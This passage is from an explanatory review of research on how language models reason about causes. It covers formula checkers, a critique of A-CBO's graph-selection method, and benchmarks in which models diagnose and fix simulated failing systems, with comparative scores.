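The program tries these rules and the ordinary rules of probability in every order, for up to 20 steps, to see whether they connect the model's formula to the one in the key. He and colleagues tested it on CLadder with four small models from 2023 and 2024. The table shows the percentage of formulas that each method accepted, and the percentage DoVerifier accepted after the models revised their formulas using its feedback.

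| Model | Exact match | GPT-4o as judge | DoVerifier | DoVerifier, after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57 | 60 | 73 | 93 |
| Mistral 7B | 58 | 80 | 94 | 99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 88 | 66 | 90 | 98 |
| Gemma 7B | 80 | 58 | 84 | 87 |

Exact matching missed more than a third of the formulas from Mistral that DoVerifier accepted. GPT-4o was sometimes a worse judge than exact matching. It accepted only 66 percent of the formulas from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, although 88 percent matched the answer key exactly, so it must have rejected at least a quarter of the exact matches.

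DoVerifier depends on the graph as much as CALVER does, and here the graphs came from the models' own responses. If a graph was wrong, DoVerifier could treat a wrong formula as equivalent to the right one. He and colleagues define accuracy by what the rules can derive from the graph, so the table doesn't show how often this happened.

The program that generates the feedback points out problems such as conditioning on a mediator, but it doesn't read the question, so it could steer a model towards a valid formula that answers a different question. The researchers also acknowledge that some of the improvement may come just from giving the models a second try.

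### Is there a ceiling on choosing the right graph?

If these checks depend on the graph, it matters whether a model can find the right one. Roy and Parbhoo base their claim that fine-tuning and prompting are bound to fail on a limit that tightens as graphs get larger:

1. Treat the model as giving each possible answer a score, which it calculates by applying learned weights to fixed features of the text.
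2. Two texts that share nearly all their words have nearly the same features.
3. Their scores can therefore differ by at most B × κ × √(2δ), where B limits the size of the weights, κ limits the size of the features and δ measures how different the texts are.
4. With d variables, the list of correlations grows roughly as d², while the part that differs stays short. So δ shrinks as 1/d², and the largest possible difference in scores shrinks as 1/d.

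Going from 6 variables to 12 would therefore halve the largest possible difference between the scores of a right and a wrong answer. But a model still answers correctly if it scores the right answer only slightly higher.

The argument also applies to any long question with a short answer, because the two texts in step 2 are the same question followed by different answers. It therefore implies that a model can't reliably determine whether a name appears in a long document, which is easy for current models. The mistake is most likely the assumption of fixed features.

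Roy and Parbhoo's solution, A-CBO, takes the choice of graph away from the model. The model proposes up to eight graphs that might fit the correlations. A program then finds the question of the form "Does B change if we set A?" whose answer would best distinguish between them. The model answers three times, and the program uses the majority answer to update each graph's probability, assuming that one answer in ten is wrong. This repeats for up to 20 rounds.

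Suppose the candidates are the chain A → C → B and the fork A ← C → B, each with a probability of 0.5. B changes when we set A in the chain but not in the fork. If the model answers that B changes:

P(chain) = 0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

A second answer in favour of the chain raises its probability to 0.99. But the "intervention" is only a question to the model, and nobody has actually set A to any value. The correlations fit both graphs equally well, so the program would become almost certain of a graph that the evidence doesn't favour.

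Roy and Parbhoo assume that the model answers these questions correctly more than half the time, and that some intervention would distinguish the true graph from every other candidate. They acknowledge that the second assumption may not hold for all graphs with the same correlations. Even if both hold, their formula for the number of rounds can't be right. With eight candidates and an error rate of 10 percent, it gives one round, but one yes-or-no answer isn't enough to identify the true graph among eight.

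A-CBO's reported gains are nevertheless large. On Corr2Cause, it raised the F1 score from 34 to 93 for GLM-5.1 and from 27 to 73 for LLaMA-7B, a small model from 2023. On graphs with 21 to 24 variables, GLM-5.1 with A-CBO was right 80 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for a fine-tuned model.

A-CBO's high scores on Corr2Cause are hard to explain. A valid claim must hold in every graph that fits the correlations, but A-CBO checks it against only one, so it should accept many invalid claims, such as "A causes C" in the example. The paper is also inconsistent about the larger graphs. Every right answer is "no" according to the text, but between 16 and 46 percent are "yes" in a table. Until someone reproduces these scores, they are weak evidence that questioning a model can replace an experiment.

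### Do agents run the right experiments?

Other researchers have given models simulated worlds that respond to their actions. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) put 12 models in charge of failing production systems, such as a greenhouse whose yield had dropped. Each system had about 25 controls. The model could run 15 experiments on batches of 400 units, analyse the data with code and then recommend a fix.

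The names of the controls were realistic, but the researchers assigned their causal roles at random, so prior knowledge was no guide. Some systems had confounders that made a useless control look important, or a control that improved the reported outcome without improving the real one. A fix passed if it achieved at least 90 percent of the best possible improvement:

share of improvement = (result with the fix − result with no change) / (best result − result with no change)

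In one greenhouse, more frequent watering could raise the yield from about 690 to 1,040 grams per square metre per week. The researchers accepted a fix only if it brought the yield to at least 1,005 and the model explained the cause of the problem well enough.

Averaged over three runs on 54 systems, 43 percent of GPT-6 Astra's solutions were accepted, compared with 32 percent for GPT-6.1 Sol and 17 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models were below 4 percent. The next table shows how far some of the models got in their first run, as a percentage of systems. A "true lever" is a control that acts on the cause of the problem.

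| Model | Tested a true lever alone | Tested it in the helpful direction | Tried a working fix | Recommended a working fix | Also explained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94 | 89 | 50 | 50 | 41 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 87 | 44 | 50 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 17 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 67 | 59 | 15 | 15 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 54 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

The GPT-6 models usually found the right control but often missed the right dose or a second control that the fix needed. Claude Opus 5.5 more often failed to test the right control at all. No model fixed more than 6 percent of the systems with two independent causes, or of those that needed different treatment for different subgroups.

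Models that had tried a working fix recommended it 95 percent of the time. They did better than the older models that noticed a flaw in a causal claim but didn't act on it, perhaps because a successful trial is easier to act on than an objection.

A second part of the benchmark gave less encouraging results. The question usually named the comparison or decision to be made, and the model had to gather the data. With no limit on the number of turns, 35 percent of the failed runs had already produced strong evidence for the right answer. The true figure could be noticeably different, because another model judged which evidence was strong, and it agreed with a human on only 85 percent of a small sample.

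Success on one part poorly predicted success on the other. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered up to 90 percent of the main questions in the second part correctly but fixed almost none of the failing systems. GPT-6 Astra was the best at fixing them but scored between 41 and 77 percent on those questions, depending on how the researchers organised its work.

Results also varied between runs. GPT-6.1 Sol had 43, 22 and 31 percent of its solutions accepted in three attempts at the same 54 systems. Some of this variation may be because the models saw only their latest result and their own notes. Showing them the full history raised GPT-6 Astra's acceptance rate from 41 to 56 percent but did not change GPT-6.1 Sol's.

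A simple program did as well as the best models at finding fixes. It ranked the controls by their correlation with the outcome, tested the top three in both directions and then adjusted the dose. It fixed 53 percent of the 540 systems in the full test, compared with 37 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. The program had an advantage because it kept all its data in memory, and it never fixed a system with two independent causes. But on the simpler problems, systematically testing the obvious candidates worked better than the experiments most models chose.

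### Is the problem the experiments or the reasoning?

*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these two sources of error. In its November study, 13 models had to find the direct causes of an outcome among variables with random names, using a limited budget for observations and experiments. One model found the right causes in 14 of 15 worlds when the researchers gave it data from well-controlled experiments, and in 9 when they gave it the same amount of poorly controlled data.

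A well-controlled experiment in this setting holds the other variables fixed. If A affects the outcome only through B, changing A while B is free to vary will change the outcome, which makes A look like a direct cause. Holding B fixed removes the effect. When the relationships were linear, models with smaller budgets never ran such an experiment, and models with the largest budget did so in only 15 percent of cases.

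Liu and colleagues attribute 94 percent of the errors they could classify in the linear worlds to the design of the experiments rather than to the reasoning afterwards. This probably overstates the difference between the two, because their method assigns each error to the first step that failed, so a model that never ran a good experiment had no chance to misinterpret one. They also report that in 80 percent of the linear cases with stored observations, the model already had enough data to identify the direct causes but didn't do the necessary analysis, which looks at least partly like a failure of reasoning.

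### What does each check require?

| Check | What it requires | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Several answers to one question | Mistakes that most answers share, and valid answers that split the vote |
| CALVER | A causal graph, plus probabilities if the answer is a number | Mistakes in the graph |
| DoVerifier | A causal graph and a formula | Mistakes in the graph, and formulas that answer another question |
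| A-CBO | A list of correlations and a model's opinions about interventions | Mistakes in those opinions |
| Experiments | The power to change things, and enough trials | Effects and combinations that nobody tests |

If a user has the patient table but doesn't know whether the rows record age or post-treatment blood pressure, CALVER would approve opposite verdicts depending on which graph it was given. A randomised trial would show whether the treatment helps on average, and it wouldn't require a graph.

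Often nobody can run a trial, because it would be unethical or the events are in the past. The answer then depends on a causal graph that somebody has to justify. A graph-based check can't justify the graph, but it does require the model to state it, so a person can inspect it. A doctor who couldn't follow the model's calculation might still notice that the arrow from age to recovery was missing.
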